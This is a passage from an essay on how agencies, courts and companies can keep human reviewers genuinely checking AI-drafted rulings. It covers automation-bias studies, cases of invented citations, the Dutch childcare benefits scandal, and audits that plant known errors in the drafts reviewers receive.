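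They think the act already sets some minimum conditions. An agency that uses a mathematical model has to explain the model's assumptions and defend them if challenged, so an agency that uses a language model should have to explain why it chose that model, how it wrote the prompts and checked the outputs, and why it trusts those outputs. The agency must also deliberate, and a person who merely approves the output has not deliberated. A federal appeals court has warned that officials who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may fail to consider public comments. A model's summary could be skewed too, particularly if the prompt assumes that the rule is going ahead.

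Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. They admit that agencies may never hand over so much of the work, and leave open how far the conditions apply to more modest uses. The duty to explain the tool transfers most easily to individual cases. Nevada could publish its test results and prompts without slowing any appeals, and claimants would then know which kinds of errors to look for.

In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* (2026), an essay for a symposium on the law blog Balkinization, Cofone starts from the principle that courts and agencies must still defend their reasoning when they use AI, and that AI sometimes makes this harder. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's software gave some families higher risk scores because of characteristics such as dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims were not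 told why they had been flagged, so they had no reasoning to examine. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

A Nevada referee gets a draft with reasons and legal citations, so she can check far more than the Dutch reviewers could. But she may accept a fluent explanation that has little to do with what produced the result, whereas a reviewer who sees only a score knows she has no explanation.

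### How closely do people check drafts?

Ping warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for more information. The evidence for it is mixed. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed applications with help from an AI. Those with the better AI put in less effort and assessed applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. If referees react the same way, improving the tool's accuracy from 90% to 97% could make them worse at finding the remaining errors, although the total number of wrong rulings might still fall.

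Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) got a more reassuring result in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The last experiment took place soon after the childcare scandal, which may have made officials warier. None of these studies asked anyone to review a drafted ruling with reasons and citations, so it remains uncertain how often a referee would miss a bad one.

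Some examples come from the courts themselves. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge had signed an order, apparently drafted by one party's lawyer, that relied on cases that do not exist. The state's Court of Appeals threw the order out. Pasquale mentions two federal judges whose staff used generative AI for orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Several people had the chance to look up the citations, which would have exposed these errors. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), by contrast, a British tax judge disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the papers, and said that he had checked the summaries and that the decision was his own.

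A private company can also take on a duty to have people decide. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2025), patients' families alleged that an insurer had used an algorithm in place of doctors to end payments for nursing care. The insurer denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions, and a federal court in Minnesota let the families' claim for breach of contract go ahead. A store that tells customers "our team reviews every appeal" may be making a similar promise.

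An agency would have to test its reviewers to find out whether they really review. According to Pasquale, the law professor Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" but doubts that anyone can easily define or verify rubber-stamping. Samaha also notes that the people who want such checks often lack the power to impose them. Planting known errors is a narrower test that doesn't require a definition of rubber-stamping. Airports show their baggage screeners occasional fake images of weapons and count how many they miss. Nevada could similarly slip faulty drafts into its referees' work, for example with a repealed statute or a missing document, and if a referee signed one, withdraw it before it reached a claimant.

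If the employee who handles the kettle appeal opens the agent's draft first, she will probably read the message log to confirm it. The store could show her the log, the dates and clause 4.2 first, and let her open the draft only after she has recorded a provisional answer and a one-line reason. If her answer differs from the draft's, she would explain her final choice, whether or not she changed her mind. This would take a few extra minutes for each late return, so the store might reserve it for cases where its own error may have caused the delay.
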